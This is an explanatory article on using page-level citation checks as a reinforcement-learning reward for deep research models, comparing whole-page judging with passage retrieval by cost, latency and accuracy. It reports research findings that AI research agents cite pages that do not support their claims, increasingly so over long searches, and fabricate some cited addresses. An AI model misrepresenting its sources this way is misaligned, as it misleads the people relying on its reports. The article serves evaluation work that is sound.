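# Checking claims against full web pages at a cost that reinforcement learning can bear

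## What checking a report against its sources involves and what it costs

Deep research systems are language models that search the web, read what they find and write long reports with citations. Developers can train such a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many reports, a program scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to write reports like those that scored well. One possible score is the share of cited statements that the cited web pages support. To compute it, a second model has to compare each statement with its page, which takes dozens of comparisons per report and tens of millions over a training run. Web pages are long, and providers of the most capable models charge by the amount of text the models read, so the check can become very expensive.

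The check matters because cited pages often don't support the statements attached to them. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models write cited reports, fetched the cited pages, and asked a language model whether each page supported its statement. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the statements. The researchers then raised the limit on tool calls (searches and page visits) for two of the models. With a limit of 2 calls, the pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's statements, but this fell to 46% at 10 calls and 17% at 150. Claude Opus 4.6's figure fell from 80% to 58% over the same range. More than 92% of links still worked and more than 92% of pages were still on topic throughout, so testing only for those would have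 missed the decline. The decline matters because people use these systems for long searches, though two models are weak evidence for a general rule, and the researchers had reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judging model's verdicts by hand.

### From a sentence to a reward

In an invented example, a report on tidal power contains the sentence "The Harwick plant generated 41 gigawatt-hours in 2023, enough for about 12,000 homes", followed by a link to the operator's results page.

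A program first has to find the sentence and pair it with the link. Onweller and colleagues do this with an ordinary parser and no language model. Writers often put one citation after several sentences, so the parser attaches each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to break the text into atomic claims, each stating a single fact. The Harwick sentence then becomes two claims, one about output and one about homes, and needs two checks instead of one.

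Next, the program requests the page and receives it as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. A converter strips the code and leaves plain text or Markdown, a light notation for headings, lists and tables. The program then sends the text and the claim to a checker, any model that decides whether a text supports a claim. The checker is often an LLM judge, a general language model with a prompt that describes the task.

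Suppose the operator's page has a table listing 41 gigawatt-hours for 2022 and 38 for 2023, and also states that the plant supplies about 12,000 homes. The claim about homes passes, but the claim about output fails because the writer took the number from the wrong column. A checker that judges the sentence as a whole should fail all of it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* by Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) describes a similar case, in which a report calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The cited page is on topic but contradicts the claim, because it defines the series as an infinite sum.

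Leung and colleagues ask their judges for a 1 or a 0 with a reason, and a 0 covers contradicted, missing and unverifiable facts. Chen, Li and colleagues use three labels: supported, contradicted and insufficient. Separating the last two helps a person find out what went wrong, but it doesn't affect a reward that counts only supported claims.

Checking whether the cited page supports a claim is narrower than checking whether the claim is true. Suppose the plant generated 41 gigawatt-hours in 2023, but the operator's table misprints the figure as 38. The checker should mark a claim of 41 as unsupported and accept a claim of 38. The judge has to go by the page and ignore any other information it has about the plant's output. The resulting score measures how faithfully a report represents its sources, so a report that accurately repeats a bad source can earn full marks.

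The last step turns the verdicts into a number. If the pages support 27 of a report's 36 cited claims, the reward is 27/36, or 0.75. The choice of denominator matters a good deal, because a reward based only on cited claims leaves the uncited ones unchecked. Chen, Li and colleagues divide the number of supported claims by the number of cited claims to get citation faithfulness, and by the total number of claims to get claim groundedness. On one set of general questions, OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research scored 64% on the first measure and 29% on the second, because many of its claims had no citation.

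The training procedure then compares reports with each other. The model in training, here called the report writer, makes several attempts at the same question. Each complete attempt, from the first search to the finished report, is a rollout. In group-relative training, of which GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is the best-known form, the procedure takes each rollout's reward, subtracts the average for its group, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation:

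advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes the choices in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely. A report with a reward of 0.75 is therefore reinforced if its group averages 0.65 but discouraged if its group averages 0.85. With 36 claims per report, one wrong verdict changes the reward by about 0.03, which can be enough to change which of two similar reports scores higher.

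### How a checker can be wrong

A checker makes a false acceptance when it accepts a claim the source does not support, and a false rejection when it rejects a claim the source supports. Many papers call these false positives and false negatives. The counts below describe an invented checker tested on 200 claims whose right answers people have settled.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
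|---|---|---|---|
| Page supports the claim | 135 | 15 (false rejections) | 150 |
| Page does not support the claim | 10 (false acceptances) | 40 | 50 |

The checker gets 175 of 200 claims right, a plain accuracy of 87.5%. It rejects 15 of the 150 supported claims, a false rejection rate of 10%, and accepts 10 of the 50 unsupported claims, a false acceptance rate of 20%. It is therefore twice as likely to err on an unsupported claim as on a supported one, even though it makes fewer false acceptances than false rejections.

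Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on supported claims (90%) and the accuracy on unsupported claims (80%), here 85%. Researchers prefer it because plain accuracy depends on the mix of claims. A checker that accepts everything would have a plain accuracy of 75% on the claims in the table, but a balanced accuracy of 50%. In the test set of Leung and colleagues, who planted errors, the pages support 18.4% of the claims. A checker that rejects everything would have a plain accuracy of about 82% there, and its balanced accuracy would again be 50%. However, a lenient checker and a strict one can have the same balanced accuracy and still push a report writer in different directions.

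### What a fetched page contains

The text that reaches the checker is rarely a clean article. It may include menus, cookie-consent banners, advertisements, lists of related stories and footers. The crawler in *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a project that trains research agents, deletes navigation bars, sidebars, footers, scripts and embedded media before it converts a page to Markdown. It also deletes every hyperlink, because models break raw web addresses into very long runs of tokens. (A token is the unit of text that models read and providers charge for, about three quarters of an English word.)

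Simple cleaning leaves a lot of text on a web page besides its main content. In *An Index-based Approach for Efficient and Effective Web Content Extraction*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) had five people mark the main content of web pages and kept the 62 pages on which they agreed well. After rule-based cleaning and conversion to Markdown, only about 34% of the text was main content, and about 6% of the marked content had been lost. Some sites keep their main text inside scripts, so a crawler that deletes all scripts also removes that text. A checker would then reject a good citation because of a fault in the converter.

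Tables can make numerical claims especially hard to check. If the converter flattens the Harwick table into "2022 2023 41 38", the checker has to guess which figure belongs to which year. Columns, footnotes and page breaks in PDFs cause similar problems.

Some fetches return nothing useful. Onweller and colleagues trace their failures to missing pages, blocked access (paywalls and defenses against bots) and timeouts. Failure rates varied widely by writer, with one failed link in 2,159 for GPT-5.4 and 19% for Llama 4 Maverick. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that commercial models and research agents fabricate 3% to 13% of the addresses they cite. A server can also return a success code but send only a login form or an error message, and a program that checks only the code will mistake this for the page. The developer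 has to decide how to score these failures. A score of zero penalizes the writer for a paywall that a human reader might get past, while leaving the claim out of the average lets the writer cite unreachable pages without penalty.

Page length determines most of the cost, and measurements of it vary widely with the kind of page and how much it has been cleaned. Chen, Xu and colleagues cite the HTTP Archive, which tracks the size of web pages, for a median of about 223,000 tokens of source code per page in August 2025. Removing the scripts and styling leaves about 9,000 tokens. Wikipedia pages are shorter on average. Those retrieved for *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) had a mean of 3,851 tokens, but they ranged from 13 to 124,439, and one in a hundred exceeded 26,409. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web documents, the median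 HTML page has only 337 tokens and the median PDF 1,292, but a quarter of the collection's text is in documents of at least 131,072 tokens. The total cost depends on the mean length, which a few huge documents can pull far above the median.

### The price of one training step

The reading cost of one training step is a product of four numbers:

cost per step = reports per step × claims per report × tokens read per claim × price per token

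*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trained a report writer for 4,000 steps, with 32 questions per step and 8 rollouts per question, or 256 reports per step. On a separate test, its answers averaged 35.8 citations. If each training report had 36 citations, with one claim to check for each, every step would require 9,216 checks.

The remaining values are assumptions. Each cited page has 10,000 tokens after conversion, close to the HTTP Archive median without scripts and well above the Wikipedia mean. Each report cites 12 different pages, so three claims share a page. A checker that works from passages receives two passages of 1,000 tokens each. The calculation leaves out the instructions and the claims, which are short compared with a page.

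If the checker reads the whole page for every claim, it reads 9,216 × 10,000 tokens per step, or about 92 million. If it reads only two passages per claim, that is 9,216 × 2,000, or about 18 million. If it reads each page once and judges all three claims together, it reads 256 × 12 × 10,000, or about 31 million.

Prices per token vary widely. In 2026, OpenAI lists *GPT-6 Astra* at $10 per million input tokens and the mid-priced GPT-6 Sol at $2, while Google lists Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at $0.30. Providers change these prices often. The table uses them to calculate the cost of input text over all 4,000 steps.

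| What the checker reads | Calls per step | Tokens per step | Tokens in 4,000 steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole page, one claim per call | 9,216 | 92 million | 369 billion | $3.69 million | $737,000 | $111,000 |
| Two passages, one claim per call | 9,216 | 18 million | 74 billion | $737,000 | $147,000 | $22,000 |
| Whole page, three claims per call | 3,072 | 31 million | 123 billion | $1.23 million | $246,000 | $37,000 |

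The choice of model affects cost more than the choice of reading method. GPT-6 Astra costs 33 times as much per token as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, while using passages cuts the text by a factor of five and grouping cuts it by a factor of three. The figure of $737,000 appears twice because Sol is a fifth of Astra's price and passages are a fifth of the full text. A developer with that budget has to choose between running Astra on passages and running Sol, a weaker judge, on the full text.

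The savings also depend a lot on the assumed page length. At the Wikipedia mean of 3,851 tokens, reading whole pages takes about 35 million tokens per step, and reading two passages instead saves a little under half of that. A typical German academic page has only 337 tokens, so there is nothing to cut. The savings are larger for very long documents. A single PDF of 131,072 tokens has as many tokens as thirteen of the assumed pages, and OpenAI doubles the input price of GPT-6 Astra for prompts above 272,000 tokens.

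Output costs extra, at $50 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra. A verdict with a one-sentence reason might take 100 tokens, which adds $46 to each step. That increases the $922 cost of reading whole pages with Astra by 5%, and the $184 cost of reading passages by 25%. If the judge generates 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the output costs $461 per step, two and a half times as much as reading the passages. Reading passages instead of whole pages therefore saves a smaller share of the total cost when the judge reasons at length.

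### Calls and waiting time

Besides costing money, each call takes time, and providers cap the number of requests and tokens a developer may send per minute. If a call takes 5 seconds and the developer can run 100 at once (both assumptions), the 9,216 calls for one training step take nearly 8 minutes. Over 4,000 steps, that comes to 21 days of checking. Onweller and colleagues ran 15 evaluators at a time, which suits an evaluation, but at that rate the rewards for a single training step would take 51 minutes. Reading whole pages within the 8 minutes would also mean sending about 12 million tokens a minute, which may exceed the developer's cap.

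Using passages lowers the bill more than it helps with this limit, because each call gets shorter but there are still 9,216 of them. Grouping claims by page cuts the calls to 3,072 and the wait to under 3 minutes, if a call with three claims takes no longer than a call with one.

Fetching pages also adds delays, since a slow site may need several retries. The training procedure cannot compare the eight reports in a group until it has all eight rewards, but it can write the next reports while the checker finishes the previous ones, so less time is lost to waiting. OpenAI halves the price of GPT-6 Astra in batch mode, where answers are not immediate, but that discount is of little use to a training run that needs its rewards within minutes.

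Developers have four main ways to deal with these costs. They can pay for a strong model to read every page in full. They can retrieve the relevant passages and show the checker only those. They can train a small model for this one task and run it on their own hardware, where they pay for computing time instead of tokens. Or they can have the checker judge many claims in one call. Developers can combine some of these methods. The choice depends on how much accuracy a checker loses when it reads less or judges more claims at once, whether an expensive judge is worth its price, which checking errors distort what the report writer learns, and how much of a training run to spend on checking.

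## The case for having a strong model read the whole page

A checker can only use the text it receives. If an earlier step passes on only two passages from a page, that step determines which sentences count as evidence, usually with a much weaker model than the one that gives the verdict. If it drops the sentence that settles the claim, no later step can recover it, however capable the judge. The main argument for accepting the higher cost of reading the whole page is that it avoids this risk.

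The risk that retrieval misses evidence grows with the number of sentences a claim depends on. If retrieval finds each sentence 95% of the time and its misses are independent, it finds all the evidence for a claim that depends on three sentences 86% of the time (0.95³). Losing a supporting sentence leads the judge to reject a true claim, while losing an exception or a correction leads it to accept a false one.

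### Claims that need more than one passage

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) argue that methods that match claims against short snippets were designed for simple facts and may not suit claims in research reports that require reasoning over full documents. Their checker, DeepFact-Eval, has a language model summarize each document it finds, then asks follow-up questions about the document, because summaries omit details that can determine whether a claim is correct. It was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, an established snippet-based checker, though the two differ in many ways besides how much text they read.

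Checking excerpts instead of the whole page works worst for claims that depend on passages far apart. Suppose a report says that the invented Harwick plant generated less electricity in 2023 than in 2022 although it ran more turbines. The operator's page gives the output in a table near the top and the number of turbines in a section on maintenance, thousands of tokens further down, so neither passage supports the claim alone.

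Qualifications are a worse problem, because the judge gets no sign that anything is missing. The page might open with the claim that the plant supplies about 12,000 homes, and have a note at the bottom explaining that this assumes every turbine is running at full capacity. A judge that sees only the opening will accept a report's unqualified statement that the plant supplies 12,000 homes. Huang and colleagues include neglected qualifiers in their list of errors, which they drew up from a pilot study of real model failures.

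Tables cause both kinds of error. To check that Harwick produced more than the operator's eight other plants, a judge needs all nine rows. If the passage ends after the sixth row, Harwick may have the highest output of the six, and the judge may accept a false claim. To check the plants' combined output, the judge also needs the unit, which may appear only in the header.

Some claims are about what a source leaves out, for instance that the operator publishes no maintenance costs. Two passages that don't mention these costs are poor evidence for the claim, because the costs could appear elsewhere on the page. Verifying the claim requires the complete text, which is available only if the converter kept all of it.

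A passage can also refer to things that are named only elsewhere on the page. "It supplied 12,000 homes that year" is of little use without the heading that names the plant and the paragraph that gives the year. If the operator runs several plants, the judge may attribute the figure to the wrong one.

The same difficulty arises in the report. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, a benchmark for expert reports, give an example in which one sentence says, with a citation, that a type of solar cell exceeded 45% efficiency in laboratories. The next sentence attributes "this dramatic increase" to layers of different semiconductors and has no citation. Their program asks a language model which earlier sentences each sentence depends on, and uses the answer to collect the sources:

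sources to check = the sentence's own citations + the citations of the earlier sentences it depends on

If the model picks the wrong earlier sentence, the checker must still find support in the source before the claim passes. However, each inherited citation adds a page to read.

The benefit of having a strong model read the whole page depends on how common such claims are. If a report mostly copies single figures from single sentences, checking it against passages found by a good retrieval step would lose little accuracy.

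### How evaluators run the check

A whole-page check begins by ruling out links to pages that are not worth reading. In slides on its benchmark LiveResearchBench, Salesforce AI Research sorts citation errors into invalid addresses, irrelevant pages and unsupported claims. A program can find most dead links without a language model, and a cheap model can often recognize a page on the wrong subject. A strong model then reads the remaining pages in full to find unsupported claims.

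*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure. The benchmark sets 100 research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, and includes a citation check called FACT. A language model first extracts each statement from a report, together with the address it cites. If several statements cite the same address for exactly the same fact, the model keeps only one, so a writer gains nothing by repeating itself. FACT then fetches each page as plain text through a service called Jina Reader. The judge receives the statement and the page text and answers "support" or "not support".

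Du and colleagues compute two scores from the verdicts. Citation accuracy is the share of a report's distinct statement-address pairs that pass, averaged over all tasks, and a report with no citations gets zero. The number of effective citations is the average number of passing pairs per report. Perplexity's research agent had the highest accuracy of the four agents they tested, at 90%. Google's had 81% but averaged about 111 effective citations per report, far more than Perplexity's. That works out to roughly 137 checks for each Google report, almost four times the 36 in the cost example above.

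The original judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-priced model. On 100 pairs that people had also judged, it agreed with 96% of their "support" verdicts and 92% of their "not support" verdicts. If the human verdicts are right, its false rejection rate is 4%, its false acceptance rate is 8% and its balanced accuracy is 94%. Du and colleagues found the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro about equally accurate and chose Flash to save money. These results are encouraging for whole-page reading, but less so for the idea that the reader must be a top model. The sample is small, and at least one of the two error rates was measured on 50 pairs or fewer.

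Human verdicts are also less reliable on difficult claims. Huang and colleagues asked doctoral-level specialists to check claims from reports in their own fields, and hid some test claims with known answers among them. The specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right at first. Their task was harder than reading one cited page, because they had to check claims against the wider literature.

In May 2026 the maintainers of *DeepResearch Bench* replaced the citation judge with GPT-5.4-mini. In their announcement, they compared the model that scores report quality with human judgments, but not the one that checks citations. They still use Jina to fetch pages, and a copy of the project's code page, *deep research bench*, carries a warning that Jina may fail on some links or return different text from what the research agent saw. Even a judge that reads the whole page may therefore be checking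 a citation against text the agent did not read.

Shao and colleagues published the full prompt for a similar check. They tested DR Tulu and other systems on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The prompt contains the text of a web page, followed by a list of claims from a report that cited it. For each claim, the judge returns the claim itself, a true-or-false value for whether the source fully supports it, and a short explanation. If the page is empty, contains only filler or shows an error message, the judge returns an empty list. Those claims then have no verdict, so a failed fetch does not automatically count against them.

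Two details of the prompt make it lenient. First, when only a paper's title is available, the judge should count the claim as supported if the title suggests that the paper is relevant. This avoids penalizing writers for citing papers behind a paywall, but a relevant title can't show that a paper contains a particular finding. Second, in the worked example, the source lists Veterans Day and Halloween as "US holidays", and the sample answer accepts the claim that Veterans Day is a "national holiday". The explanation mentions only the date. By the same reasoning, the judge would accept Halloween as a national holiday.

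The amount of text also differed between systems in this test. Shao and colleagues used the cited snippets where a system provided them, as DR Tulu does, and fetched the full page where a system gave only a URL. The judge therefore had more text in which to find support for the second group's claims.

### How reliably models read long pages

Whole-page checking depends on the judge finding and using the relevant sentences in a long input. Early research gave reasons to doubt that models could do this. In 2023, Liu and colleagues showed that models answering questions from several documents made less use of information in the middle of the input than at the beginning or end. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) summarizes work from the same period in which Shi and colleagues added irrelevant information to school mathematics problems and found that accuracy fell substantially. These findings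 concern models several generations old, but newer tests still check for the same effects.

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from Chinese developers. They put a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of an input of about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. In one version, the rest of the input was similar problems with worked solutions, and in another it was similar problems without answers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle, for an older and a newer model from each of four developers.

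| Model | Worked solutions, 64,000 tokens | Unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash (older) | −88 | −76 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (newer) | −32 | −56 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX (older) | −34 | −26 |
| GLM-5.1 (newer) | +2 | −36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (older) | 0 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (newer) | −4 | −32 |
| Kimi k2.5 (older) | −6 | −54 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (newer) | +2 | −20 |

Three of the newer models kept a steady accuracy when the target problem was surrounded by worked solutions, even at 64,000 tokens. When the surrounding problems were unanswered, all four newer models lost at least 20 points at only 8,000 tokens, and those from GLM and DeepSeek did no better than their predecessors. With 50 problems per condition, differences of a few points mean little, but these drops are much larger. The failures therefore depend heavily on the kind of surrounding text, not just its length. When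 the target problem was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. On a page that lists thirty power plants, a checker might similarly take a figure from the wrong plant.

However, the experiment changed the question's position, and a checker's prompt can always put the claim last. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the problem at the end of the 8,000-token inputs, all nine models came within 4 points of their normal accuracy. Shao and colleagues' prompt already puts the claims after the page.

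Smaller models are also sensitive to where the evidence sits on the page, which a developer cannot choose. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) tested three open models of 12 to 14 billion parameters with the evidence at ten depths. It measured how much of the benefit of seeing the evidence alone remained when the evidence was inside a long text. In all three models, that share fell sharply as the text grew and was lowest at 32,000 tokens. Two of the three kept nearly the full benefit when they received the evidence in compact form, which favors passages over whole pages, at least for judges of this size.

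The weak spots also differ between tasks. In *MGAL* (2026), models that had to fill gaps in a document most often skipped those near the beginning. *LongCrafter* (2026) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to find evidence in long inputs. The comparison models became less accurate as the evidence moved later, falling to about 71% in one case and 40% in another. The models trained on LongCrafter's data stayed close to perfect with the right document anywhere from first to twentieth place. Training therefore seems able to remove most of the sensitivity to position, at least when the task is to locate a document.

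Checking a claim takes reasoning as well as finding the right sentence, and long inputs may also affect that reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave models the same problems alone and after a long stretch of Shakespeare's plays, and found that the added text shortened their reasoning. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) notes that failures on long inputs are often associated with complex reasoning rather than length alone. This complicates the case for reading whole pages, because the claims that most need the full text, such as totals and comparisons, also need the most reasoning.

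These results probably understate what the best judges can do, because neither Zhang and colleagues nor *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization* tested a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Developers' own announcements may not supply the missing results. Zhang and colleagues checked the main results tables of four recent releases and found none of seven well-known families of long-context tests.

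A judge can also have the right text and ignore it. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, asked models for a verdict and the sentences that supported it, deleted those sentences, and asked again. A model that relied on the text should then have said it lacked enough information. Instead, the models often kept their verdict and cited an unrelated sentence or none at all, which Deng and colleagues attribute largely to facts memorized in training. Some of these verdicts may be legitimate, since a document can state a fact twice. The problem affects judges that read passages as well as judges that read whole pages, and a stronger model may have memorized more facts that it can use in place of the text.

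### Price, delay and distraction

The obvious objection to whole-page reading is its price. In the example of 9,216 checks per step, having GPT-6 Astra read a whole page for every claim costs $3.69 million over the run. Token prices tend to fall, which would make the extra cost easier to accept. Whole pages would still cost five times as much as passages, though, because a fall in token prices makes every method cheaper in the same proportion. Judging all the claims about a page in one call would narrow the gap.

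Falling prices don't reduce delay. Shao and colleagues switched off their citation reward after 650 of 4,000 training steps, partly because it had stopped improving results and partly because the many calls to outside services greatly slowed training. They switched it back on for the last 650 steps after citation quality dropped. Sending whole pages also reaches a provider's limit on tokens per minute sooner than sending passages does.

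A better way to reduce distraction by irrelevant text is to remove menus and advertisements, put the claim after the page, and choose a judge that does well in tests of position. But cleaning a page also discards text, and can remove some of the main content.

The case for reading whole pages is strongest for pages of ordinary length. The median page is about 9,000 tokens with scripts removed, which is short for a current model, and Du and colleagues' results suggest that even a mid-priced judge handles typical citations well. A PDF of 131,072 tokens is twice as long as the longest input in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and there is much less evidence that a judge will notice a qualifying note deep inside it. Truncating such documents doesn't help, because the notes are often at the end.

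## The case for checking only the relevant passages

A PDF of 131,072 tokens may contain only one or two sentences that bear on a given claim. Almost all the text that a strong model reads when judging the claim against the whole document can't change the verdict. Much cheaper models can find the few relevant paragraphs, so the judge has less to read and fewer similar names and figures to confuse.

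Cutting up a text also has costs. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, split the total loss into three parts:

total loss = loss from cutting + loss from combining + loss from reading

A system that reads a text in pieces loses accuracy when a conclusion depends on facts in different pieces, when the model misreads a piece, or when the system merges correct results badly. Xu and colleagues show that if the loss from one model reading the whole text at once grows faster than linearly with the text's length, while the loss per piece stays bounded, working in pieces must be more accurate beyond some length. Their experiments fit this pattern, but they used GPT-4o and other models from 2024. Several newer models stay accurate on some tasks at 64,000 tokens, so texts probably have to be longer now before working in pieces is more accurate.

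Their system reads every piece, so it saves no tokens. Retrieval saves tokens by selecting the passages worth reading, but it reduces accuracy further whenever it misses the evidence.

### A retrieval pipeline step by step

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline, built for DeepHalluBench, a benchmark for detecting unsupported claims in everything a research agent writes, including its notes between searches. The researchers rejected checking every claim against full documents as too expensive and too sensitive to noise.

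The program first cuts each document into passages of 15 consecutive sentences. If a sentence averages 25 tokens, a passage has about 375 tokens, and a 10,000-token page is cut into 27 passages.

An embedding model called bge-m3 then turns each passage, and the claim, into a vector (a long list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program compares the claim's vector *a* with each passage's vector *b* by cosine similarity:

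similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The program discards passages that score below 0.4. This step takes little compute because the program can embed a page once and reuse the vectors for every claim that cites it, including claims in other rollouts.

A second model, the reranker, reads the claim and one surviving passage together and scores how well they match. It can pick up details that a single vector blurs, such as which year a figure belongs to. However, it has to run separately for every pair of claim and passage, so the embedding filter comes first. The program keeps the five best passages, a number usually called K.

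Those five passages total about 1,900 tokens, close to the 2,000 in the cost example. The checker then tests whether they support the claim, using a small classifier and, for uncertain cases, a language model. A claim passes if at least one document in scope supports it.

Retrieval also makes wider searches affordable. When a claim's cited pages don't support it, Zhan and colleagues search everything else the agent retrieved, sometimes hundreds of documents. They label the claim misattributed if they find support there and fabricated if they don't. For Salesforce's agent, 21% of claims were misattributed and 11% fabricated. Reading 200 pages of 10,000 tokens each in full would take 2 million tokens for one failed claim, which would cost $20 with GPT-6 Astra.

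The pipeline reached 95.2% accuracy on FEVER, a set of claims about Wikipedia, and 87.3% on SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims. In both tests it had to find the evidence as well as judge it. But Wikipedia articles and scientific abstracts are cleaner than most web pages, so these results are weak evidence of how well the pipeline handles flattened tables or cookie banners. Zhan and colleagues could not measure how often retrieval finds the evidence in real research sessions, because nobody has marked where the evidence is. They also tell the judge to accept a claim in ambiguous cases, which makes false acceptances more likely.

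### How retrieval misses the evidence

An embedding model represents a whole passage with one vector, so irrelevant sentences dilute the relevant one. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that an evidence sentence scored higher alone than when followed by the rest of its document. The models also gave higher scores to text that was short, put the evidence early, or repeated the query's wording. A short passage that repeats the claim's wording can therefore outrank a longer one that shows whether the claim is true.

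Retrieval errors also depend on what the evidence says. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight embedding models on passages that named different answers. The models gave higher scores to passages naming an answer that the models rated as likely, even when those passages stated the wrong relation. Suppose a page says that the Harwick plant's owner has a sales office in London, and says elsewhere that its headquarters are in Wick. A search for the headquarters might return the London passage.

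A claim used as a query already contains an answer, so the bias may be weaker in claim checking. If the bias persists, retrieval will miss evidence most often for surprising facts, which are among those readers most need checked. It will also return misleading passages for claims that are plausible but wrong.

### Where to cut

The simplest method starts a new passage after a fixed number of tokens or sentences, but a boundary can separate a figure from the sentence that explains it. Overlapping the passages helps only when the evidence is about as short as the overlap. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) uses passages of 512 tokens, with 25 tokens shared between neighbors. On a page of 10,000 tokens, this overlap increases the number of passages only from 20 to 21. It keeps roughly one sentence intact at each boundary, and does little for a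 table or a two-sentence explanation.

Another method places the boundaries where the topic changes. In *SEEK* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the program embeds every sentence and calculates a score for each gap between two sentences:

topic shift = 1 − similarity (average of the 3 sentences before, average of the 3 sentences after)

The program averages each gap's score with those of the neighboring gaps, so that one odd sentence doesn't create a boundary. It then cuts at the gaps whose averaged scores are in the document's top 5%, subject to a maximum passage length, and adds a small overlap between passages. Passages would average about 20 sentences under this rule, but a long discussion of one topic can stay whole while a short aside gets its own passage. For each claim, the program retrieves 20 passages, reranks them, and joins the best five into one prompt.

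Kumar and colleagues compared their method with fixed 512-token passages and with a simpler method that looks for topic changes between adjacent sentences. On RU22FACT, a set of claims about the war in Ukraine, their method scored 0.89 to 0.90 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each verdict category equal weight. The simpler topic method scored 0.78 to 0.79 and fixed passages 0.71 to 0.72. The gain was much smaller on X-FACT, a set of claims in 25 languages. On the part that resembled the training data, their method scored 0.64 to 0.67 and fixed passages 0.61 to 0.65. A language model also rated the evidence their method retrieved as complete for 54% of X-FACT claims, compared with 42% for fixed passages.

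Many of these pages were fact-checking articles, which often introduce a rumor, investigate it and then state a verdict. In one Hindi example, the new method kept all three in one passage, so the model could read the answer directly. An operator's results page has no such verdict, so the benefit there may be smaller.

Caspari and colleagues tested eight ways of cutting documents into passages, using three embedding models and two document collections, and the methods that took more compute rarely beat plain passages. With one embedding model and a million documents, fixed passages put the right document among the top 100 results for 57% of queries, compared with 48% for cutting by topic. But they measured whether a search found the right document, whereas a checker already has the document and needs the evidence in it kept together. Their results are good evidence against using complex cutting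 to improve search, but weaker evidence against using it to keep an explanation together.

Adding the page's title to every passage takes little compute and did well in many of their tests. It also helps the checker, since "It supplied 12,000 homes that year" makes more sense under the title "Harwick tidal plant: results for 2023". *DeepSciVerify* (2026), a system for checking citations of scientific papers, uses more context than a title. It first tries to settle a claim from the paper's abstract. If that fails, it gives the model a passage as the main evidence and keeps the abstract as background.

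A language model can also write a short introduction to each passage that explains where it fits in the document. In tests by Caspari and colleagues, this rarely improved retrieval over plain passages, and they put the cost at $9.60 to $14.73 per 10,000 documents. The example training run fetches 3,072 pages per step, so the introductions would cost about $12,000 to $18,000 over 4,000 steps.

### Checking at several scales

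A developer can avoid choosing a passage length by using several at once. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, present a system called HallDetect that divides a source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces. This gives at most 31 pieces, and HallDetect checks the claim against all of them, with no retrieval step. For each piece, a model of 435 million parameters estimates the probability that the piece supports the claim and the probability that it contradicts it. The score uses the highest of each:

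score = highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction

The strongest support and the strongest contradiction can come from different pieces. Oukelmoun and colleagues give the example of an invented eight-sentence article about a transit plan and the false claim that the mayor opposed it. The strongest support, at 0.18, comes from a sentence about a council member who voted against the plan. The strongest contradiction, at 0.86, comes from a sentence in which the mayor praises it. Subtracting the second from the first gives a score of −0.68, so the claim fails. The mayor's sentence would have carried less weight if the article had been checked as a whole.

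On a set of news summaries, the same small model caught 52% of the unfaithful summaries when it compared each full summary with the full article. HallDetect caught 96% to 100%, but 36% to 42% of the summaries it flagged were faithful. HallDetect also breaks each summary into claims, and Oukelmoun and colleagues didn't test how much of the gain came from that. They report that splitting text can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, which produces false contradictions.

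The high number of false alarms is partly due to a rule that fails the entire text if any claim is contradicted. That rule would work badly as a training reward. If the checker wrongly found a contradiction in 5% of claims, independently, it would fail 84% of flawless reports with 36 claims (1 − 0.95³⁶). A reward based on the share of supported claims avoids this problem.

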